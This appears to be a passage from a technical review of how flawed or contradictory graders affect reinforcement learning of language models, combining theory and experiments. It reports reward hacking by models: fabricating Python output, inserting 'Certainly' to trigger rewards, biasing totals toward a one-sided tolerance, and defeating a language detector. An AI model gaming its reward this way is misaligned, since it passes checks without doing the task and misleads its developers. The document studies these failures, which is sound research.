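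Let $s$ be the standard deviation of one task's contribution to the push, $N$ the number of tasks, and $r$ the correlation between the contributions of any two tasks over repeated runs of the pipeline. The standard error of the average is

$$s\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{N}}$$

If the tasks err independently, $r = 0$ and the formula becomes the familiar $s/\sqrt{N}$. If they all make the same mistake, $r = 1$ and the average is as uncertain as a single task. In between, the second term vanishes as the pool grows and the first stays. The average is as reliable as an average over

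$$\frac{1}{r + (1-r)/N}$$

independent tasks, which is never more than $1/r$. With $r = 0.1$, 10,000 tasks count as about ten independent ones. A pool of 100 would already count as nine.

If reports are correct half the time and the pipeline is equally likely to make a task accept or reject the line, each task's gap is +0.5 or −0.5, with a mean of zero and $s = 0.5$. Over 10,000 independent tasks, the average gap would typically be about 0.005 away from zero, which is negligible. If the gaps are correlated with $r = 0.1$, the typical distance is 0.16. The errors still cancel on average over many pools, but a developer trains on one pool, which will usually favour one side noticeably.

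Even a small average correlation between errors can matter in a big pool, because the pool contains so many pairs of tasks. *AgentMercury* sets ten tasks in each of its 4,326 invented companies. If the ten tasks in a company always shared the same error, and different companies had unrelated ones, the roughly 43,000 tasks would count as only about 4,300 independent tasks, even though the average correlation over all pairs would be about 0.0002.

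The value of 0.1 is illustrative, not measured. Xin's 0.530 applies only to answers within one task. Panels of graders have the same limit. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine language-model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, that correlation would be about 0.44 under the formula.

### Errors that depend only on correctness

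Published theory mostly deals with a simpler kind of error. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse graders whose chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. They summarise such a grader by a quantity known as Youden's index:

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

$J$ is the chance that the grader accepts a right answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often.

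The analysis treats each prompt as a choice between a small number of recurring ways to answer it, some right and some wrong. In the simplest case there is one of each. Let $b$ be the probability of the wrong one. GRPO changes the log-odds of the wrong answer in proportion to $b(1-b)$ times the difference between the average advantages of wrong and right answers. In a large group that difference is $-J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Converting the change in log-odds back into a change in probability brings in another factor of $b(1-b)$, so

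$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive or zero, so the sign of $J$ alone decides the direction. If it is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is negative, they take over. At zero there is no systematic movement.

For any positive $J$, the equation predicts that training will reach the same endpoint as it would with a perfect grader, but later. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with $J = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps. Learning is also slow when $b$ is close to 0 or 1. When $b$ is exactly 1, the model never starts learning because it produces no right answers to reinforce.

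The result assumes that each update is small and follows its average over infinitely many answers, and that the answers come fresh from the current model. Many systems penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, which changes the endpoint so that wrong answers settle at an intermediate level. With $J = 0$ the model returns to the reference, and with a positive $J$ it stops between the reference and perfection, however long training continues. Gupta and Joshi add that the signal scales exactly with $J$ only for mean-centred advantages, since dividing by the standard deviation introduces a further factor of $1/\sigma$.

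Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight answers per problem. The researchers checked each answer with unit tests, then flipped each pass or fail result independently with fixed probabilities. They used no penalty for diverging from the reference model. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each, and measured the result on 594 held-out problems.

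| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved at first attempt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The change of direction at $J = 0$ shows up clearly. Training with a grader only slightly worse than chance almost eliminated the model's ability to solve the problems. Part of that fall may have come from the training software, which gave no reward to answers that ran past the length limit. A failing model writes longer answers, so this rule lowers the effective $J$ further.

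The claim about the endpoint has much weaker support. At the end of training, the model with $J = 0.7$ had made about 73% of the gain that the perfect grader produced, and the two with $J = 0.3$ had made 40% and 23%. More training might close these gaps, but the runs were too short to show this, and the paper leaves the question open. Even if the gaps would eventually close, a developer with a fixed budget would still get lower accuracy.

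Of the two settings with $J = 0.3$, the one with only false negatives did better than the one with only false positives. The equation above explains this better than the formulas for the last stage of training, to which the paper links the result. Those formulas predict faster convergence when there are no false negatives, and they apply only when nearly every answer is right, a stage this model never got close to. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, its average at the start, $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. Training in groups of eight reduces this advantage, because the grader with false negatives rejects every answer in about 73% of groups. Even so, the model should learn about 1.25 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives.

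### Why J misses errors that depend on the answer

The source line breaks the central assumption, since the verdict depends on a feature of the report as well as on its figures. Over the whole pool, the graders accept a correct report with probability $(1-q) + qp$ and an incorrect one with probability $qp$. Subtracting gives

$$J = 1 - q$$

Again, $J$ does not depend on the share $p$. It is the same whether every task in the pool favours the line, every task penalises it, or the pool is evenly split. The index correctly describes the push on correct figures, which also has the factor $1-q$, but it contains no information about the push on the line.

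The index also changes during training. If half the reports have the line at the start, $J$ is 0.5 and the theory for random errors predicts steady progress at a reduced speed. But with a shared error, the line spreads and $J$ falls towards zero. If the tasks all penalise the line, the model drops it and $J$ rises towards 1. A measurement taken before training can't distinguish between these two outcomes. Rad and colleagues allow error rates to change over time in their equations, but they would need to know the changes in advance, and here the changes depend on what the model learns.

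Egashira and colleagues also contrast systematic errors with random noise, whose error rates stay constant throughout training. They conclude that neither the overall error rate nor $J$ is enough to predict the outcome of systematic errors.

A trigger may itself make answers better or worse. Suppose reports with the line are correct with probability $c_1$ and reports without it with probability $c_0$. A shared error gives the line a gap of $1 - c_0$, which is positive however low $c_1$ is. Once every report contains the line, the model's accuracy is $c_1$, so training on the faulty clause lowers accuracy if writing the line makes the model less careful. Egashira and colleagues measure this link between a trigger and correctness with a quantity they call the conditional advantage.

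Gupta and Joshi call the lack of an equivalent theory for exploitable errors the largest gap in the field, and Moya and colleagues fill part of it. They consider a fixed grader that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones, and track the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share grows whenever the sum of two terms is positive. The first term is never negative. For given directions of learning, it is larger when accepted errors are already more common, so these errors can reinforce their own growth. The second term depends on what right answers and accepted errors have in common. It is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. If those changes favour right answers over accepted errors, it is negative and can outweigh the first term.

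For the source line with a shared error, their condition reduces to

$$q(1-q) > c$$

When half the reports have the line, the left side is 0.25, so the share of wrong reports among the accepted ones grows if 20% of reports are correct and shrinks if 30% are. When only 1% have the line, the left side is about 0.01, so the share shrinks for any model that is right more than 1% of the time, even though the line is spreading. A developer who could see this share might conclude that the problem was going away.

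Accuracy need not fall when the share grows. In this example the line has no effect on the figures, so accuracy can only rise, though slowly. Moya and colleagues give a separate condition for reward to rise while correctness falls. The accuracy lost as accepted answers shift towards errors must exceed the accuracy gained as more answers are accepted. Their theory excludes false negatives, so it covers a pool where every grader favours the line but not a contradictory pool.

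### Graders that treat every answer alike

A grader that accepts everything or rejects everything has $J = 0$, but it doesn't mislead the model, because a group with equal rewards has no effect on training. The March sales task with the missing row usually produces equal rewards, since its grader rejects every total except the wrong one in its records. The task does harm only if the model sometimes skips the same row, because the report with that mistake would then be the only success in its group.

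Averaging $J$ over a pool hides how errors are distributed among the tasks. Suppose half the graders are perfect and the other half reject everything. Together they accept half of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, so $J = 0.5$. Random errors with the same $J$ would weaken the training signal in every task, whereas here half the tasks give a full signal and half give none. The effect on the model depends on which tasks give none. If they are scattered, the model can learn the missing skills from the other tasks, but if they are all the tasks about hospital admissions, it learns nothing directly about that subject. Egashira and colleagues note that training on a domain whose answers the grader always rejects can do no more than plateau.

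The model's own behaviour can bring about this situation. When a share $q$ of reports have the source line, all eight reports in a group have it with probability $q^8$, which is 0.4% at $q = 0.5$, 43% at $q = 0.9$ and 92% at $q = 0.99$. Such a group gives no gradient, because every report passes in an accepting task and every report fails in a rejecting one. So once nearly every report has the line, most of the tasks that reject it no longer give a gradient against it, and training on a contradictory pool can get stuck at that point.

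### Corrupted rewards

The idea that a reward can be consistently wrong is older than RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that moves between states, each of which has a true reward. A corruption function, which can vary by state, turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Repeated visits don't reveal the error, because the reading is the same every time. In RLVR, an answer to a task corresponds to a state, and a report with a source line corresponds to the shower.

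A theorem about corrupted rewards shows that no learning method is reliably good without some assumption about the corruption. For any world, one can construct another in which each true reward $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore acts the same way in both worlds, and any true reward it gains in one is offset by a loss in the other. Specifically, any agent's worst-case regret, the true reward it misses compared with the best possible behaviour, is at least half that of the worst agent.

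Even under stronger assumptions, agents can do almost as badly as possible. Everitt and colleagues show this by constructing worlds in which at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can move freely between states. The result holds both for an agent that maximises the observed reward and for one that knows about the corruption and tries to infer the true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, both can have an average regret of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second agent fails because it can't find out which states are corrupt, and the state it judges best may be one of them.

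One method they propose is to choose at random among all the states with a high observed reward, instead of going to the highest. If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this limits the average regret to about 0.06 in easy environments like these. The limit rises quickly with corruption and is about 0.86 when 40% of the states are corrupt, which guarantees little. In the source-line pool with a shared error, 40% of the reports have both the source line and wrong figures when $q = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$.

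Their other approach lets the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, as when the robot asks someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful. If at most $m$ sources are corrupt, a majority vote among more than $2m$ sources identifies the true reward. Without such a limit, the agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every source is corrupt in a consistent way. The same applies to a pool of graders. If a tenth of them wrongly accept a report because of its source line, a vote among all of them would expose the mistake, but if the pipeline copied the faulty clause into every grader, they would all wrongly accept the report and the vote would not reveal the error.

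## Experiments in which grading differs from task to task

A direct test of the source-line calculation would train a model on a pool of tasks where some graders accept every report that contains the line and others reject every such report. Existing experiments vary the grading more crudely, by reversing some of a grader's verdicts or giving some tasks a wrong reference answer, and then measure how much accuracy the model loses.

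### Inverting whole questions

In an early experiment, this kind of error seemed to do little harm until it affected a large share of the questions. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) inverted the reward on some mathematics questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and right ones earned nothing. Gupta and Joshi give the scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 75.85% with correct rewards and to 72.02% with 40% of the questions inverted, but it didn't learn with 50% inverted. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, collapsed when 30% were inverted.

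Cancellation accounts for the Qwen results. Inverting a grader reverses the sign of every advantage in a group. If 60% of the questions push towards right answers and 40% push equally hard against them, a fifth of the original push remains. At 50% nothing remains, as Rad and colleagues also predict for $J = 0$. Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each answer with a learned prediction instead of with a group, but the same cancellation applies on average.

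In the 40% run, a right answer had a 60% chance of a reward and a wrong one had a 40% chance, so on average training still favoured right answers. That 20-point difference is a fifth of what it would be with error-free grading, but it was enough for the model to learn, even though most of the early rewards went to wrong answers. If the model was as accurate on its training questions as on the benchmark, only about 7% of the rewarded answers at the start of the run were right.

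The Llama result is harder to explain. Gupta and Joshi point out that $J$ is 0.4 when 30% of the questions are inverted, which predicts only slower learning. A low starting accuracy can't be the whole reason, given Qwen2.5-7B's starting accuracy. Llama may have been less stable in training. When Plesner and colleagues trained the same Llama model on Python problems with correct tests, its score peaked at 0.658 and fell to 0.505 by the last evaluation.

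Lv and colleagues' result may also depend partly on their choice of a Qwen model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) lists it among several gains from weak or noisy rewards on Qwen2.5 models, and reports that these methods fail to transfer to Llama or OLMo, another open model family. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper's finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is related to the model Lv and colleagues trained, could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first part of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that has already seen the test problems may need very little correct feedback to do well on them.

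This experiment closely resembles a contradictory pool in one respect, because the graders of different questions reward opposite things and nothing in the prompt shows which grader applies. But the tolerance of 40% doesn't carry over to the source line. Inverted and correct graders have equally strong effects, so they cancel out when there are equal numbers of each, whereas the balance point for the source line depends on the share of correct reports. If 20% of reports are correct and 40% of the tasks accept the line, the gap $p - c$ is still +0.2, so training favors the line even though only a minority of graders accept it.

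The inverted questions also give a model little chance to learn a common habit, because they reward any wrong answer, and wrong answers to different questions may have nothing in common. Source lines, by contrast, look much the same in every report.

### Flips redrawn at every visit

Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of distributing the same number of grading errors. They trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and reversed 10% of the test results during training. They then scored the models with correct tests on 90 other problems. The table gives each model's best score, which is the average share of tests passed minus a deduction for badly formatted answers.

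| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result for the whole group of answers | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every result for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One result for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected a whole group lowered performance by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while errors that affected single answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. Most settings with errors had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but errors in single answers did more harm for both models.

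Part of the difference comes from groups in which all eight answers are right. Reversing the whole group gives every answer a reward of 0, so every advantage stays at zero and the group adds nothing to the update. If each answer instead has its own 10% chance of reversal, about 57% of these groups will contain at least one rejected answer. When only one is rejected, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, although all eight are equally correct. These updates have no consistent direction, because every answer is equally likely to be reversed, but they add a lot of noise. They also become more common as the model improves and more of its groups are entirely right.

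In groups with mixed results, a whole-group reversal keeps more of the useful information than single reversals do. Plesner and colleagues show that reversing a share $p$ of the groups multiplies the average advantage by $(1-2p)$, so reversing 10% of them leaves 80% of the correct value. Single reversals can instead reorder the answers within a group. All four patterns change the average reward by the same amount, but their average advantages can differ because the algorithm standardises each group separately.

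A longer series of runs on Qwen3 8B tested higher rates of whole-group reversal. The average of two late evaluations stayed within one point of clean training at rates up to 20%, then fell 1.4 points below it at 25% and 2.0 points below it at 30%. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the real loss could be several times larger than the measured one. In a small check on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, the model scored 0.600 after clean training and 0.603 at a rate of 30%, but training had raised its score only from 0.540.

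Reversing one test for a whole group is the pattern most like a faulty grading clause. If one of a problem's three tests is reversed, a correct program gets 2/3 of the reward and a program that fails all three gets 1/3, so the correct program still ranks higher. However, a program that fails only the reversed test gets the full reward. The behaviour this favours differs from problem to problem, because each problem's tests check a different function. Learning to fail a test about sorting does not help with a problem about dates. In a contradictory pool of report-writing tasks, by contrast, the grading of every task depends on the same source line.

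The reversals change from visit to visit, so at a reversal rate of 20%, a problem visited ten times in training has about a 97% chance of being graded correctly on more than half its visits. A fixed contradictory clause would make the grading wrong on all ten visits, and the model could then learn the wrong answer to that problem. This is a real danger when training reuses a pool of 374 problems many times.

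This difference may disappear in a very large pool. If training uses each task only once, a permanently inverted grader produces the same update as one inverted by chance on that visit. So persistence alone does not make contradictory errors worse than the flips in these experiments. Contradictory errors can still do more damage because their grades depend on a feature of the answer that the model can learn to add or leave out.

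One variant of the experiment separates misleading graders from useless ones. For each group, one random draw decides whether to reject every right answer, and another decides whether to accept every wrong one. If both have a 10% chance, 81% of groups keep their correct advantages, 1% have them reversed, and 18% have equal rewards and no effect on training. Reversing whole groups with a 10% chance leaves 90% correct and 10% reversed. Both methods have the same error rates and the same average advantage (80% of the correct one), but the variance is half as large in the variant. These figures leave out the deduction for bad formatting, which stayed correct throughout and gave the model something to learn from even when half the groups were reversed.

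### Wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang, in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute that training tolerates bad grading. They argue against Lv and colleagues that random flips are a poor model of rule-based graders, which always give the same answer the same verdict. They raise a more serious objection to a study by Rulin Shao and colleagues, which had reported that training on reference answers that were all wrong came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang found that many of those answers were actually right.

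The dataset was supposed to contain only wrong reference answers, taken from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers that a checker had marked incorrect. Zhu and Kang sampled 20 of these and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, of which only one was stored, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, compared the supposed mistakes with that list using Math-Verify and a second model, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers.

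They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set, using groups of 16 answers. Accuracy was lower than after training on correct references, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on problems from AIME (a competition for advanced school students) and 8.5 on problems from AMC (an easier competition). The average drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all of them were.

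These errors stay constant, so they resemble the errors in a generated pool more closely than random flips do. They are mostly task-specific, because the wrong answer to one problem does not help with the next. But training on them produced some general habits. The model earned 149% more reward on average than it did on clean data, since it was already inclined to make the mistakes that the graders now accepted. Its answers became shorter, dropping from 1,343 to 932 tokens on the AIME problems. It solved slightly more problems than the untrained model at the first attempt, but up to 6.1% fewer when it had several attempts.

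The small improvement at the first attempt probably comes from formatting. Training with a grader that accepted any answer in a LaTeX box led to similar or better accuracy than training with entirely wrong references. Every grader in the set, however wrong its reference, requires an answer that it can find and read. All 12,769 tasks share this requirement, so training can teach it even though their wrong answers push the model toward conflicting behavior.

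### How much of the dispute remains

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sides by distinguishing between kinds of error. Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that follow the model's own mistakes. This distinction explains much of the disagreement, although the measured losses conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. With half the references wrong, plain GRPO and its variants ended roughly 3 points or more below clean training on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points with rewards inverted on 40% of questions, and at 50% the model learned nothing. At these rates, wrong references seem no more harmful than inverted rewards, and possibly less so. The comparison is rough because the algorithms and models differ, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had less room to improve than a model starting from 4.82%.

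A small calculation, which comes from neither study, shows why wrong references should be milder at the same rate. Let $w$ be the share of tasks with a wrong reference, and $h$ the share of the model's wrong answers that match it. In a task with a correct reference, being right is worth 1. In a task with a wrong one, a right answer earns nothing and a wrong answer earns $h$ on average, so being right costs $h$. The average value of being right is

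$$(1-w) - wh$$

An inverted grader accepts every wrong answer, so $h = 1$ and the value reaches zero when half the tasks have inverted graders. If only a fifth of the wrong answers match the stored reference, $h = 0.2$ and the value stays positive until about 83% of the references are wrong. The formula assumes that the model's accuracy is about the same in both kinds of task, and it omits division by the standard deviation.

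It also shows how much the contamination could distort the earlier study. If 16.4% of the supposedly wrong references are correct, the value of being right is $0.164 - 0.836h$, which is positive whenever fewer than about one in five wrong answers match the reference. A dataset that its makers describe as entirely wrong could therefore still reward correct answers on balance.

When Zhu and Kang replaced the references with random ones, such as integers between 1 and 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. They stopped these runs after two passes because performance was collapsing. This result appears to conflict with the claim in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that a wrong label can influence training only if the model can produce an answer that matches it, which suggests that absurd references should be nearly harmless.

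This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that labels the model can't match have no effect. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that chance matches were rare but had a large effect. When one answer in a group of 16 matches, it gets an advantage of +3.87. An answer that ends in a guessed whole number matches more often than a careful one, and although guessing rarely produces a match, it does so equally often in every task. Random references would then reward guessing consistently across tasks.

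Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by people. BIRD is a collection of questions about databases, each with a query meant to answer it. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its training tasks and corrected 372 (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original queries, even on a test set whose errors had been fixed. This is the most realistic evidence in the dispute, but the study reports only the total effect, so it can't show whether the errors did harm separately or together. Several wrong queries could easily reflect the same misunderstanding of one database.

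More training may not recover these losses, although the theory for random errors predicts that it would. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments, training with clean references and training with wrong ones both stopped improving accuracy after three passes through the data, and the gap remained. Fixed errors therefore seem to lower the final accuracy rather than just delay improvement, although three passes on one model is limited evidence.

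### Negated and missing criteria

When a grader adds up points, a single clause can contain a contradiction while the rest of the grading stays intact. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria worth positive or negative points. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the points divided by the largest possible total. In one of their examples, an introduction to reinforcement learning earns six points for explaining the agent, the environment and the reward, and loses seven for confusing the environment with the reward.

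With ordinary rubric rewards, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 23.4 before training to 52.0 on a set of 500 medical questions. Gupta and Joshi report that negated rubrics instead lowered the score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did much less harm. Negated rubrics therefore seem to have destroyed most of the ability the model already had. Gupta and Joshi compare negated rubrics to a negative $J$ and incomplete rubrics to a smaller positive one.

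If every rubric is negated, the error is shared, because all the tasks train the model in the same wrong direction. The result is still useful for understanding contradictory errors, since it shows how differently a model responds to a reversed criterion and a missing one. Suppose a criterion is worth a share $v$ of the total points and the prompts don't reveal how each grader treats it. Leaving it out of 40% of the tasks reduces its average value to $0.6v$. Negating it in those tasks reduces its average value to $0.6v - 0.4v = 0.2v$, which is twice as large a reduction from the same number of faulty clauses.

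The effect of opposing clauses also depends on how a grader combines them. If rubrics are additive, and a share $p$ of the tasks adds $v$ for a source line while the rest subtract $v$, the line is worth $v(2p-1)$ on average, regardless of how many reports have correct figures. The clauses then cancel at an even split, which they do not under the all-or-nothing graders in the original example. An additive rubric also still checks the figures in every report, with or without the line. Contradictory clauses should therefore do less harm in a pool with additive rubrics than in one where a single clause can decide the whole reward. None of the published scores tests this, and dividing by the standard deviation would change the exact numbers.

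### Whether models learn the wording

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues give some indirect support to the prediction that a model can learn a different habit for each wording, because training seems to have tied a behaviour to the text of the prompt. One method they compared, MeRF, includes the full rubric in every training prompt. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.8 on the medical questions, against 52.0 when the rubrics were used to determine the reward but were not included in the prompt. The base version of the model, which has had no instruction training, scored 21.7 and 42.0 respectively.

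Zhou and colleagues' method varies how many criteria the model sees across the answers in a group, and withdraws the criteria early in training. It scored 56.4, and showing all the criteria until the end of training scored much lower. They suggest that long exposure makes the model rely on the added guidance instead of the original instruction. If so, the model learned more to meet criteria it could read than to meet them unprompted. Similarly, it might learn to add a source line only under the wording that rewards one. The scores could also be lower because answers written with the same criteria in view resemble each other more, which leaves smaller differences within a group to learn from.

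Gupta and Joshi describe no study that trains a model on paraphrase drift itself. Their search covered English-language work up to September 2026, and they warn that it may have missed studies that use other terms, possibly including research on conflicting instructions. The predictions for contradictory clauses are therefore based on theory and on experiments with other kinds of error.

Testing them need not take much computing time, since one training run by Plesner and colleagues took about 64 hours of processor time on H100 chips. An experimenter could vary the share of tasks that accept the source line and see whether the line spreads when that share exceeds the share of correct reports. Running each mixture twice, with and without wording that reveals the rule, would show whether the model learns one habit or two. The experiment would also need a control pool with the same mixture of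 wordings but correct graders throughout, because mixing tasks can itself lower scores. When Zhou and colleagues trained on several subjects together, the medical score was 54.2, compared with 56.4 when they trained on medical tasks alone.

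## Experiments with one flaw repeated in every task

Egashira and colleagues came close to testing a shared error directly. They trained models on program-generated sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and graded every answer with the same deliberately flawed rule. Because they knew the correct totals, they could track both true accuracy and the reward from the flawed rule throughout training.

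### One rule for 32,000 sums

Each sum has between three and six numbers with several decimal places. Egashira and colleagues trained two models without instruction training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with a correct grader. The training algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each of 500 training steps, the model received 64 new sums and wrote four answers to each, so it saw 32,000 sums with no repeats. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new sums, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

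| What the grader did wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejected correct answers that contained a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejected correct answers that did not contain one | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepted totals within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted totals within 100% of the correct one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
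| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The last two rules differ only in the word they reward, but rewarding "Certainly" left Qwen with moderate skill, while rewarding "python" left it far worse than before training. This is because the models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly worked through the sum correctly, whereas those rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. One such answer gave −33.054 for the sum above, which comes to 79.637.

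"Certainly" has much the same effect as the source line in the earlier calculation. Once every answer contains it, the model stops learning arithmetic, and accuracy stays roughly where it was at that point. Nearly all the answers that contain "python" are wrong, so accuracy falls almost to zero as more answers include it.

The plateau reduced Qwen's reliability more than its ability. The "Certainly" model solved 90.0% of sums at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% for the model with the correct grader. The "python" model solved only 4.0%. Some of the apparent progress on the plateau may not reflect better arithmetic, because the untrained Qwen model already solved 53.3% of sums on the first attempt when it sampled its words less randomly.

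Egashira and colleagues repeated the main runs with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and with OLMo3-32B for 250 steps. "Certainly" and the tolerances again produced plateaus, and "python" again produced a collapse. With one of the other algorithms, the tolerance runs plateaued but began to decline slightly after about 200 steps.

### When the flaw fires only some of the time

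In another set of runs, the rule gave the undeserved reward to only some answers containing the trigger, chosen at random. When answers containing "python" received it 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen at first followed the same pattern as before, then began to recover after about step 100. When they received it half the time, the model didn't exploit the trigger, and accuracy rose almost as fast as with a correct grader.

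A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests why. Let $f$ be the chance that the flaw fires on an answer with the trigger. Let $c_1$ be the share of answers with the trigger that are correct, and $c_0$ the share of answers without it. The trigger then adds, on average,

$$f + (1-f)\,c_1 - c_0$$

to an answer's reward. For "python", $c_1$ is close to zero, so this is roughly $f - c_0$. If the flaw always fires, the word pays better than honest arithmetic for as long as the model makes any mistakes. At $f = 0.8$ it stops paying once 80% of ordinary answers are correct, and Qwen can get past that level, since it reached 85.6% with correct grading. At $f = 0.5$ it stops paying once half of them are correct. The word would still pay early in training, when only a fifth of ordinary answers are right, so the half-time result also depends on the model improving at arithmetic before the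 habit takes hold.

For "Certainly", $c_1$ and $c_0$ are about equal, so the expression becomes $f(1-c)$, which is never negative. The word should therefore spread however rarely the flaw fires. But among answers with the word, a correct one gets $1-f$ more reward than a wrong one, so the model can keep learning arithmetic even after nearly all its answers contain the word. This fits the results, in which the runs with "Certainly" and the runs with the tolerances did better when the flaw fired less often.

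These runs also suggest what would happen if a pipeline copied a flawed clause into only some of its tasks. If half the tasks had the flaw and the model couldn't tell which from the prompts, the average value of the trigger would be the same as with $f = 0.5$, although the same rule would apply to every answer within a task. A hopeless way of answering that the flaw rewards could then die out, provided the model can learn to do the task properly, but a harmless habit would probably still spread.

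### Tolerances

Graders of numerical answers often accept a margin of error. Egashira and colleagues tested margins of 10% and 100% of the correct total. With the 10% margin, a grader accepts answers from about 71.7 to 87.6 when the correct total is 79.637. By about step 50, nearly all the models' wrong answers fell inside the margin and earned the full reward. After that, almost every group had equal rewards and training stalled. The 100% margin lowered final accuracy by only 2 to 4 points more than the 10% margin did, presumably because the 10% margin was already easy to hit.

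Training didn't collapse in these runs because working more precisely never reduced a model's reward. That changed when the researchers kept only the half of the interval above the correct total, or only the half below it. This one-sided rule accepts fewer wrong answers than the symmetric one, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo.

For example, suppose the correct total is 1,000 and the model's errors put its answers anywhere between 950 and 1,050. A symmetric margin of 10% accepts all of them, so it doesn't push the model in either direction. A rule that accepts only totals from 1,000 to 1,100 rejects the half that fall below 1,000. The model could then earn more reward by calculating exactly or by adding about 50 to every total. Adding 50 would put all its answers in the accepted range, although almost none would be right. The bias is the same in every task, so the model has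 to learn this adjustment only once.

A symmetric margin isn't always safe either. When training started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, nearly every symmetric margin the researchers tried led to a collapse. Only a margin of 0.01%, the same as the tolerance in the checking program that Xin audited, gave a plateau. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct totals, so rewarding them didn't push it to improve. That would explain a plateau, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell.

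### Rejecting every English answer

The most extreme false negative in the study was a rule that gave no reward to any answer in English. At the start, it rejected nearly every correct answer. Training still recovered, though more slowly than with the other false negatives.

Such a run needs very few rewards to start learning. Suppose 1% of answers escape the rule and a fifth of those are correct. One answer in 500 would then earn a reward, which is about one every two steps at 256 answers per step. It would be the only success in its group of four, with an advantage of +1.73. Groups without a success don't affect the model, so it learns nothing from the thousands of unfair rejections in them. The rare rewards all go to answers that are both correct and not recognisably English, and training reinforces both properties. A false positive is more dangerous because it lets the model earn the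 reward without getting the sum right.

The rule still changed the models' behaviour across the whole pool. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software. Neither habit affects a score based only on the final number, but someone who asked a question in English would notice it. A shared false negative can therefore amplify a habit as thoroughly as a shared false positive does, even if it does not harm the skill the tasks were meant to teach.

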